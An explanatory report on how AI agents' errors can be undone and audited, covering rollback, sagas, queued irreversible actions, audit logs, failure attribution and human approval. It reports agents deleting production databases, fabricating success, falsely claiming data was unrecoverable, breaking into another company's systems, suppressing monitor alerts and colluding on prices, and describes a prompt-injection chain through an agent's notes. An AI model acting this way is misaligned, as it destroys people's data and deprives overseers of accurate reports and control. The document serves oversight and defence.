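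The proof assumes that undoing a command restores the old state exactly. STRATUS therefore refuses commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, when asked to delete a file, it moves the file to a backup disk instead. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, especially when outside systems are involved, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

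Researchers tested the STRATUS agent on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of cloud-repair problems, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. It solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents, and the researchers credit much of the improvement to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try another. These models are now old, and a newer one might need fewer attempts. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that several companies use similar agents in production, but warns that every report of their success comes from the company that built the agent and that none has been independently replicated.

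The safety test in step 4 would be the weak point for an accounts agent. STRATUS would keep an invoice posted at ten times its value, because the error sets off no alert and breaks no machine. The wholesaler would need a different measure of severity, such as the number of postings that don't match their invoices.

Rollback removes the mistake along with its effects. In STRATUS, the other agents never see the states that a failed repair passed through. They need only the current state of the service, but an auditor who wants to know why it was down for four minutes has to find the failed attempt in a log. The log must therefore be stored outside the part of the system that the undo agent restores.

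### Sagas

A task cannot be rolled back when its steps take place in several organisations' systems, since an airline, for example, will not restore its database to suit one customer. "Sagas", a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes a way to handle long tasks. A saga divides a task into steps T1 to Tn, which each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating action, C1 to Cn. If step j fails, the program runs the compensating actions from C(j−1) back to C1.

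*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents, using a trip to Germany as an example. The agents book a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight, and plans again. To make this possible, it records the inputs and result of each booking, how to cancel it, and which later steps depend on it.

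A compensating action is equivalent to a correcting entry. If an agent cancels a hotel booking, for example, the hotel's records will contain both the booking and the cancellation, and the traveller may have paid a fee. The task ends in an acceptable state, though it differs from the one before the task started.

SagaLLM also has separate agents check each result, because Chang and Geng doubt that a model can validate its own work. In March 2025 they tried four problems from a planning benchmark on Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. One problem is to plan a family's Thanksgiving dinner for 6 p.m., with airport pickups and a turkey that somebody must watch. The model must then revise the plan after a 1 p.m. message that the father will land three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, halved the airport drive to 30 minutes, cut half an hour from the side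 dishes and moved dinner to 6:30, although the prompt ruled out all four. Asking for further revisions in the same conversation did not reliably fix these errors. o1 kept to every constraint but added half an hour of traffic that nobody had mentioned.

SagaLLM addresses this by storing the constraints and everyone's last known position outside the conversation, and by having two checking agents, each with its own short context, review the new plan. The dinner shows how a correction can introduce new errors, since the first plan was workable and the revision introduced the four violations. These schedules are single worked cases on models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often that happens now. They also test planning rather than the reversal of real bookings, which is what sagas were originally for.

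### Holding back what nobody can undo

No compensating action can unsend an email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore sort an agent's actions into classes before it starts:

- Reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, run immediately, and the system compensates for them if the task fails.
- Actions that can wait, such as writing a local file, take effect only when the task succeeds.
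- Irreversible actions, such as emails and bank transfers, stay in a queue until the system has settled everything that they depend on. The model receives a message that the action is queued and carries on.

They tested this on retail customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1, giving every tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks with no leftover or duplicate effects. Most of the alternatives they built for comparison, including one based on sagas, finished between zero and two, but replaying the task from saved checkpoints finished 16. The queue's advantage was clearer in a separate test, in which Atomix stopped all 500 emails it should have stopped and sent all 500 it should have sent.

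The queue helps only if a programmer has classified each tool correctly and something finds the error while the action is waiting. A queue alone would only have delayed the wholesaler's $14,500 payment, but holding each payment until a program had compared its amount with the invoice would have prevented it.

Programmers similarly delay changes by making them on a branch, a separate copy of the code that they merge into the main version after review. The wholesaler's agent could write entries 6231 and 6232 as a draft in the same way. Somebody would compare the draft with the current ledger, and the software would then post both entries or neither.

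### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases, offered staged changes of this kind. It also offered soft deletion, which removes an item from normal use but keeps it recoverable for a set time. Despite these safeguards, an agent deleted a Railway customer's production database in April 2026.

The customer was PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent one request to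 Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this request had deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups.

The token gave access to everything in the account, the widest scope Railway offers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway admits that narrower tokens existed but that the company's setup process made the broad one easiest to create. Anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately.

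PocketOS at first had to work from a three-month-old backup. Botcrawl reports that the company reconstructed customers' records from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails, which were in other companies' systems that the agent could not reach. Railway then recovered the data, though its account of the backups differs from Crane's. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site for every customer. In either case, PocketOS could not restore its own database and depended on Railway to do it.

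Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API and now delays the deletion of backups too, so the agent's April request would be easy to reverse today. But soft deletion only helps if somebody notices in time, and a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon will be permanently gone by Sunday afternoon. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers could not work without the database, but nobody would notice within two days that last year's invoices were missing. For records that people seldom open, the wholesaler would want a window of months, and the agent's token should not allow it to shorten that window or purge deleted records early.

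When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This answer fits the facts, but the model generated it afterward in reply to an accusing question. It is much weaker evidence of the agent's reasons than Railway's record of the request is of what happened.

### Whether agents notice their own errors

Abdelwahab writes that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He gives no figures, and Railway sells tools that it says will contain such agents. Experiments provide some evidence on the narrower question of whether models recognise their own mistakes.

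Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two positions. In one version the user's message contained the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other the error was at the start of the model's own answer, and the model had to continue from there. A model that corrects the user's error must know the right answer, so a failure to correct the same error in its own text cannot be due to ignorance. Tsui defines the blind spot as

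B = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Tsui found a similar average, 64.5%, in 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. The errors ranged from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions.

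Adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced models' blind spot to errors in their own text by 89.3%. With reasoning switched off, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of its own errors without the word and 79.3% with it. Tsui traces the fault to training examples, which mostly contain polished answers and rarely show someone making a mistake and fixing it. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that include corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

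Models that reason before they answer had little or no blind spot, which agrees with the adding experiment, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to most current agents. The figure also comes from errors that Tsui planted. Models were also tested on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, and they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when the same text came from a user. They missed the rest whether the text was their own or a user's, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognize the errors. Showing a model its work again may therefore achieve little for most real errors without new evidence.

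Delray's invoice gives the accounts agent such evidence. The agent also benefits from working in a new session, where it reads entry 6204 as data from the ledger rather than as its own words. Tsui suggests that passing one agent's output to another as outside input may help for the same reason. Chang and Geng distrust self-checking partly because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but these concern what formal systems can prove and have no clear bearing on whether a model can spot an extra zero.

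### Repairs that fail halfway

An agent that finds an error still has to repair it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover when a tool fails, using simulated payment, database and other business systems. Each task was run twice, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, the system carried out the request but the agent never received the confirmation.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, two recent commercial models, completed about 79% of the runs without a fault. When the confirmation was lost and the harness just repeated the call, they recovered in only 21% of the cases that they could otherwise complete. In 58% of all runs, the outside system carried out the action more than once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a retry as "a duplication" rather than a correction.

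Corrections are as vulnerable to this as payments. Suppose the agent posts −$14,500 to cancel entry 6204, loses the reply and posts it again. After the $1,450 goes in as well, the balance is

14,500 − 14,500 − 14,500 + 1,450 = −13,050.

The firm would have the same balance if it had overpaid Delray by $13,050, so a clerk who looks only at the balance might demand a refund of money the firm never paid.

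The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the harness repeats a request, so the receiving system can recognise and ignore the repeat. Sah and colleagues found that keys raised recovery to only 33%, because most of the simulated systems did not check them. When they made every system check, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. The models were the same, so the low recovery mainly reflects the harness and the tools. The ledger could use "cancels 6204" as a key and accept it only once.

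Faults in the middle of a change were harder to repair. In four tasks with several parts, repeating the call never led to recovery, and neither did adding keys. When the agent checked the state of the outside system before acting, recovery rose to 26%, all of it in one task where the agent could both see what was missing and supply it. In the Delray correction, the equivalent failure is that the cancellation posts but the replacement does not, leaving no bill in the ledger, so nobody pays Delray. A tool can prevent this by posting both lines in one database transaction, which either completes or has no effect.

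These tests used only 12 tasks, with one fault per run, so the percentages could be quite different in a real firm. They also left out sagas, because the simulated systems had no prepared compensating actions. The large effect of having every system check keys would probably carry over best, since it follows from how the keys work.

### When the correction is the mistake

The agent might also be wrong that the record needed correcting. Perhaps Delray did bill $14,500 for a year's supply, and on 1 May the agent misread an invoice it had read correctly the day before. Overwriting the entry would have removed the right amount from the ledger, but with correcting entries a clerk can still find it and reverse the correction. Keeping the supposed mistake is therefore useful even to a firm that never expects an audit.

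When errors are rare, an agent can make more false corrections than real ones. Suppose it reviews 1,000 postings, of which ten are wrong. It finds nine of the ten but also misjudges 2% of the 990 correct postings, which is about 20. Of its 29 corrections, 20 would introduce errors, leaving the ledger with 21 wrong postings instead of ten. An agent that is right about 98% of postings can therefore still make the ledger less accurate if it acts on every suspicion. Most of the false corrections would be prevented if the agent could post a new amount only after ordinary code had found it on the invoice, but the check would fail when the code misread the invoice in the same way as the agent.

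The wholesaler can let the agent correct an entry alone if the earlier entry stays readable, nobody outside the accounts system has acted on it, and a program can confirm the new value from a source that the agent did not write. A correcting entry needs only the right to append, so the agent can have this power without permission to amend or delete anything. Applied to the accounts agent, these conditions would divide the work roughly as follows:

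| Correction | Who can make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount on an unpaid bill, with the right amount confirmed from the invoice | The agent, which also notifies the clerk | The firm can reverse it cheaply |
| Wrong expense category on a posting from the same day | The agent | Few people have relied on it |
| Any entry behind a report that has left the firm, such as a tax return | The agent drafts it and a second party approves | The firm may also have to correct the report |
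| A bill that the firm has already overpaid | The agent drafts the entries and a person contacts the supplier | The money returns only if the supplier agrees |
| A suspected duplicate | The agent cancels it with a correcting entry; only a second party may delete it for good | Two similar invoices may both be real |
| A correction to an earlier correction | A second party | The agent has already read the same invoice in two ways |

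In the original example, the Delray bill was unpaid when the agent found the error, so the agent could post entries 6231 and 6232 by itself. But the finance manager already had a report with the wrong figure. The agent's notice should therefore name that report as well as the entry. If the manager had sent that report to the bank as part of a loan application, the correction would need a second party, even though the amount on the invoice was never in doubt.

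## Finding where an error came from

Correcting a ledger entry fixes the amount but may leave the cause in place. If the accounts agent posted $14,500 for Delray because a program misread the PDF, the same program may misread the next invoice. If the agent relied on a false line in its notes, a clerk has to correct the notes as well. An outside auditor who has never seen the agent at work may have to find out, months later, which of these happened.

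### What a stranger needs from the trail

The auditor needs six pieces of information about each action. The table shows them for the Marlow posting of 3 March, when the agent changed £1,840 to £1,480.

| What to record | In the Marlow case | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model saw | The invoice text, the supplier notes and the standing instructions, as they stood in the context window | Whether the agent misread the invoice or received the wrong text |
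| The call | The request to post £1,480 to packaging | Whether the error arose before or after the request |
| The result | "Posted", entry 5127 | Whether the ledger accepted the amount unchanged |
| Versions | The model, the instructions and the tools in use that day | Whether the error began with an update |
| Authority | The rule that lets the agent post without review, and the manager who approved it | Whether the agent exceeded its permission |
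| Earlier events | Links to the invoice and notes that the call relied on | Which of the many earlier events to examine |

Versions are easy to neglect because they rarely change during a run. Ojewale and colleagues use a hypothetical bank to show why they matter. A customer follows a chatbot's mortgage advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable. The bank has to establish which version of the model was answering customers that day, with what instructions and settings, and whether anybody had made an emergency change. In many firms this information is spread over configuration files, engineering tools and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose putting the same identifiers for model, data and deployment in every log entry, so that a reviewer can filter the log for one deployment and read the events in order. They concede that this shows the order of events but not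 their causes, so the bank would still have to work out why the chatbot gave that advice.

The trail should also include what the user asked for, because an auditor can't notice a missing step without knowing it was required. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model the first part of a coding agent's run and asked whether the run had already passed the point of recovery. The model detected 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point when it had only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. For errors in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the share detected rose from 3% to 22%.

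### From a prohibited action back to a web page

Ordinary logs often don't link events to earlier ones. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose a log format that does. They argue that many errors enter when the harness moves text or saved state from one place to another, and that a log of model calls and tool calls misses most of these moves. They list eight: adding a tool result to the context window, loading instructions and notes, compacting the context, writing a note, merging notes, acting on an outside system, rolling back to an earlier state, and handing a task to another agent.

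At each move, the harness adds an entry to a hash-chained log. The entry identifies the text that went in and the text that came out, along with its source, how far the harness trusts it, the permission in force and the result of any checks. The full text stays in a separate store with restricted access. Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the format with a chain of failures:

1. An agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction.
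2. The page is so long that the harness has to compact the context, and the shortened version omits a rule that the user had set.
3. The agent writes content from the page into its notes.
4. In a later session, the agent reads the note and takes a prohibited action.
5. The harness restores the agent's files, but the server that runs the model keeps its intermediate calculations from the session.

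The auditor starts with the entry for the prohibited action in step 4, which lists the permission the agent used and the pieces of text in its input. One piece is a note, and the entry for loading it links to the entry for writing it in the earlier session. That earlier entry records that the note came from a web page the harness had labelled untrusted. With a log of tool calls alone, the auditor would see an agent read a page in one session and misbehave in another, with nothing to connect the two.

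The other two faults appear in their own entries. The compaction entry lists the user's rules before and after, so the auditor can see which one disappeared. The rollback entry shows that the harness restored the files without starting a fresh session on the server. Without a fresh session, leftover calculations can influence later answers even when the text they came from is gone. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The dropped rule is a separate fault from the planted instruction. Because the prohibited action came in a later session, the auditor can't tell from the trail whether the rule would have prevented it.

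The auditor needs the earlier session's log to trace a note back to its source. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want firms to keep the relevant part of that log for as long as the note exists. If the wholesaler deleted session logs after 90 days but kept its supplier files for years, most of the links would soon point to deleted logs.

The test of the format used 240 scripted runs, half of which contained a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included dropped rules, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks. Software then followed the entries backwards to find the step where each fault began.

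| What the log contained | Share of faults traced to the exact step |
|---|---|
| Model and tool events in a common industry format | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| The full format | 98.3% |
| The full format without links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
| The full format without approvals and saved-state identifiers | 65.0% |
| The full format without before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text | 83.3% |

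The 98.3% is weak evidence of how the format would perform in a real firm, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault it was designed to capture. The lower rows are more informative. Removing the links halved the score, even though every event was still in the log. The format adds little overhead. An average entry takes 524 bytes, and the basic checks take a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of move. Detecting that a paraphrased summary has dropped a rule requires another model call, which adds more overhead, and hostile text could mislead the model.

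The links are also limited, whatever their format, because a model reads everything in its context window at once, so strictly speaking each action depends on all of it. If the harness links every action to all of that text, the auditor still has to read the whole log. If it links only the text that seems relevant, someone or something has to judge relevance. Shah and Kathrotia describe a version of this problem with trust labels, where one untrusted page makes a whole summary untrusted because the summary inherits the lowest trust level of anything in it. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

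Links to a source are easy to forge when they are made from text inside a tool result. In one study, a single planted line about where some text came from defeated a simple check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness should therefore record the source from the tool call it made and ignore any statement about the source in the returned text.

### The first wrong step and the first visible one

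People usually start an investigation where the failure becomes visible, which may be long after the error. The false deposit rule in the Marlow notes is an example. Its trail might look like this:

| Event | Date | What happened | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | The agent read an invoice for £1,840 | – |
| 2 | 3 March | The agent posted £1,480 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 March | The agent compared the invoice with the ledger and found a gap of £360 | 1, 2 |
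| 4 | 10 March | The agent wrote a rule to subtract a £360 deposit | 3 |
| 5 | 26 May | The agent posted that week's invoice £360 short | 4 |
| 6 | June | Marlow complained | 5 |

An auditor who looks only at event 5 finds an agent correctly following its notes. An auditor who works back through the last column finds the rule, then the gap, then the swapped digits in event 2. Event 1 is correct, so the errors start at event 2.

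Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal version of this search. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, adjust the later steps to fit, and call the new run τ′. Step t contains a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the Marlow case, a correct posting in event 2 would have left no gap to explain, so the agent would have had no reason to invent a deposit. Event 2 is therefore the decisive error behind all the underpayments.

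But a later error is sometimes more useful to fix than the earliest one. Event 4, the false rule, did twelve times as much damage as event 2. The wholesaler can't entirely prevent swapped digits, but it could stop the agent from writing accounting rules that no document supports.

An early error may also have no effect on the outcome. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs included at least one error that the agent recovered from. An investigator who stops at the first mistake in a log could easily blame one that the agent later corrected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* therefore recommends marking the first failure that materially changed the available path to success, and asking what would have happened without it. The guide acknowledges that no controlled test has shown that this procedure improves agents.

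The delay between an error and its first symptom can be long even in short runs. Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. Anyone who started from that message would have examined the Git command, which was correct.

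### How well software finds the first error

Searching for the decisive error by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and their co-authors collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems for a test called Who&When. Three experts spent 84.3 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then gave language models the same task. The models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half they judged to contain the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

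*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model has to locate each of 841 errors in 148 logs and identify its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on logs of agents searching for information and 5.0% on logs of coding agents. Length was part of the difficulty, since the coding logs averaged over 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process them.

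Scores have since risen considerably:

| Test | What the software has to name | Best score in the 2025 paper | High score from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The responsible agent | 53.5% | 72.3% |
| Who&When | The exact step | 14.2% | 52.7% |
| TRAIL, information searches | The place and type of each error | 18.3% | 61.6% |
| TRAIL, coding | The place and type of each error | 5.0% | 63.8% |

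The 2026 figures for Who&When come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its software first maps which steps used the results of earlier steps. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces their effects forward and their sources back, and has a model choose the decisive error. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The software correctly identified step 16 as the decisive error.

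Better models alone would not have produced this improvement. When Deng and colleagues gave the whole log to GLM-5.2, the model they used for their best result, it identified the exact step only 17.9% of the time. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents (2026)*, the source of the newer TRAIL scores, reports that recent models did no better than the 2025 ones when they were simply prompted to read the log.

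The simple method of having a model read the whole log at once may still be good enough for some purposes. With this method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the exact step in only 14.7% of the Who&When cases but came within three steps in 72.8%, compared with 69.0% for Deng and colleagues' software using the same model. A person who intends to read the surrounding steps anyway would lose little by using the simple method. However, the average run in this test has only about 22 steps, so the named step and the three on either side make up almost a third of it.

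Results are much worse on long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Half of them continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error. In one, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected the food budget but not the hotel cost, so the plan appeared to have passed a review. The best method found the exact step where the decisive error occurred in 24.1% of the runs. On a set of 200 runs, it reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, two of the stronger models of 2026.

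These low scores partly reflect disagreement about the right answer. When two people labelled the same long run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before anyone scored the software, but a method marked wrong may sometimes have picked a step that a reasonable person would also have picked. *TRAJDEBUG (2026)* reports better agreement, with a kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120.

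It would be sensible for the wholesaler to have the software propose several candidate steps, with the evidence for each, and let a person choose among them. An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues fed their software's findings into a system that rewrites an agent's reusable instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same system without the findings. Recording links between events as they happen might help more, because the software would no longer have to infer them from the text. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Shah and Kathrotia tested the two approaches together.

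Such software is most needed when nobody can read the whole log. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reportedly took about 17,600 actions over five days, and investigators reportedly judged it impractical to read them by hand. At 30 seconds an action, one person would need about 147 hours to read them all once. Investigators could also reportedly retrieve only part of the agents' logs, whereas the accuracy figures for long runs come from complete logs. If the first error is in a missing part, software that must choose a step will choose a wrong one, and its explanation may still be convincing. Logs from the systems that the agents acted on can fill only some of the gaps.

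### The agent's own account

Asking the agent what went wrong is quicker than searching its log, and the answer can be a useful lead. But the model writes that answer after the event, as it did at PocketOS, and may get it wrong.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed coding runs, claiming results or completion with false evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered. An agent's report is therefore least reliable in the runs that most need investigation. The study tested models from 2025, and newer ones may fabricate less often, but checking a claim of success against the log or the finished work takes little effort.

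An agent can also wrongly report that something is impossible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his production database. By his account, it told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data, or overwritten something he needed while rebuilding it by hand. The hosting system's list of saved states would have been better evidence than the agent's report, and a trial restore into a separate copy would have been better still.

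The best way to use an agent's account is to split it into separate claims and check each one. Suppose the clerk asks the accounts agent in June why it has been underpaying Marlow. It answers, "Marlow's invoices include a £360 deposit, which I confirmed on 10 March, so I subtracted it." The first claim is false, because the invoices contain no deposit. The second is also false, because the log for 10 March shows the agent comparing an invoice with a ledger entry but not reading any document that mentions a deposit. The third is true, because the ledger shows that the agent subtracted £360 each time. In June the agent was repeating its own note with slightly more confidence than the note justified, so it probably didn't invent the answer then.

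The word "so" in the agent's answer is also a claim about why it subtracted the money. The log shows that the note was in the context window, which makes the explanation likely but doesn't prove it. The wholesaler can test it by rerunning the step in a copy of the system, several times with the note and several times without it. If the agent posts the full amount only when the note is missing, the note caused the underpayment. The test is possible only if the trail recorded the exact text the model received and the model's version, and the provider still offers that version.

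## What an audit trail gives the people who oversee the agent

The wholesaler's log showed both the £1,840 invoice and the £1,480 posting from 3 March, but no person or program was checking it, so the error went unreported until Marlow complained in June. The people who oversee an agent can use its audit trail in four ways, and each requires something besides the trail.

| Use | What the trail supplies | What else the overseer needs |
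|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | The invoice amount and the posted amount | A person or program that compares them |
| Stopping or reversing it | The entry number and the later actions that relied on it | Time before the payment leaves, and the power to hold or reverse it |
| Assigning responsibility | The rule in force and the manager who approved it | Somebody entitled to demand an explanation and impose a consequence |
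| Discouraging misconduct | Evidence for a later audit | An agent whose choices respond to the prospect of an audit |

### From a record to an action

An agent can keep a log's findings from reaching people without changing the log. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how agents at OpenAI suppressed the alerts from a program that watches for misbehaviour. The program kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The list of people who get alerts therefore needs the same protection from the agent as the log.

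Even a prompt alert may arrive too late. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI used published company information to study how AI companies supervise their own coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026), OpenAI's automated monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but reviews it about 30 minutes later. By then a colleague may have merged the agent's code. For the wholesaler, an alert after 30 minutes would come in time to stop a 5 p.m. payment run, but not an instant transfer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible after an irreversible action.

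The person who sees the alert also needs authority to act on it. The Oxford and SaferAI team found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit finishes, but no publicly named role that can withdraw it. A firm can easily make the same omission by sending alerts to a clerk without permission to hold a payment.

Responsibility depends on people's judgement as well as on records. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital system where an AI assistant drafts visit notes and clinicians must check them. Months later, the safety office finds that some patients' follow-up care was delayed. It needs to know which version of the assistant was running and how often clinicians accepted its drafts almost unchanged. If nearly all clinicians did, the hospital's checking rule was a formality, and it would be unfair to blame only the clinician who signed one bad note.

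Instructions matter for the same reason. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard had AI agents run a simulated vending machine business for a year and told them to maximise profits. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the agents withheld refunds and colluded on prices, though nobody had told them to do so or forbidden it. Soltes calls this deliberate. A trail that included the instructions would show that the owner had asked for profit and set no limits, but someone would still have to divide the blame between the owner and the developer.

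### Approval before a change and review after it

The wholesaler's clerk could approve each posting before the agent makes it, or review postings afterwards.

| | Approval before | Review after |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits for every answer | The agent doesn't wait, but an error stands until somebody finds it |
| Reversibility | The clerk can prevent an action that nobody could undo | The clerk can repair only what is still reversible |
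| Workload | Every request needs a prompt answer | The clerk can choose the time and check a sample |

If the agent posts 200 invoices a day and each approval takes a minute, a clerk spends three hours and 20 minutes a day approving them. Checking 20 of them afterwards, at three minutes each, takes an hour.

A clerk approving a request may also see less than someone who reviews the action later. A request to post £1,480 to Marlow's account looks ordinary unless the screen also shows the invoice. Someone who reviews the posting a week later can also consult the bank statement and any message from the supplier. Approval is better suited to actions whose danger is visible in the request, such as deleting a database.

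### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on approvals, from users of Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

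An experiment reported in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. The command never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

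Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, a feature in which a model checks actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943. A person who has answered dozens of prompts apparently adds little to a good automated check. The decline over the session suggests that someone who sees only a few serious requests a day might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

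Anthropic was comparing its own product with the manual method it replaces, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study. People may be more careful when their own database is at stake. The automated check also did worse on real cases. In the earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 actions where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change did not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

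There is less independent evidence on reviewers. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports on a study that presented an AI to managers either as a tool or as an employee. The label made little difference to most of them. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, those told the AI was an employee detected about 16% fewer errors. This subgroup result needs to be replicated, but a firm loses nothing by labelling the agent's postings as software output.

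The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point to another weakness, based on analysis rather than an experiment. A coding agent submits its work with an explanation, and reviewers tend to accept the intention it states. To avoid this problem, the model in Anthropic's automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. A clerk could likewise compare the posting with the invoice before reading the agent's comment on it.

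### From approving steps to interrupting runs

Users rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

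Anthropic interprets the findings as a shift in how experienced users oversee the agent, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an outside commentary, likewise describes the findings as more nuanced than the claim that nobody reviews anything.

The figures fit that interpretation but don't establish it. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. These are mostly signs of people steering the work, and the figures don't measure how many dangerous actions the interruptions prevented. People who dislike working with an agent may also give up long before their 750th session, so experienced users may differ from new ones in more than experience.

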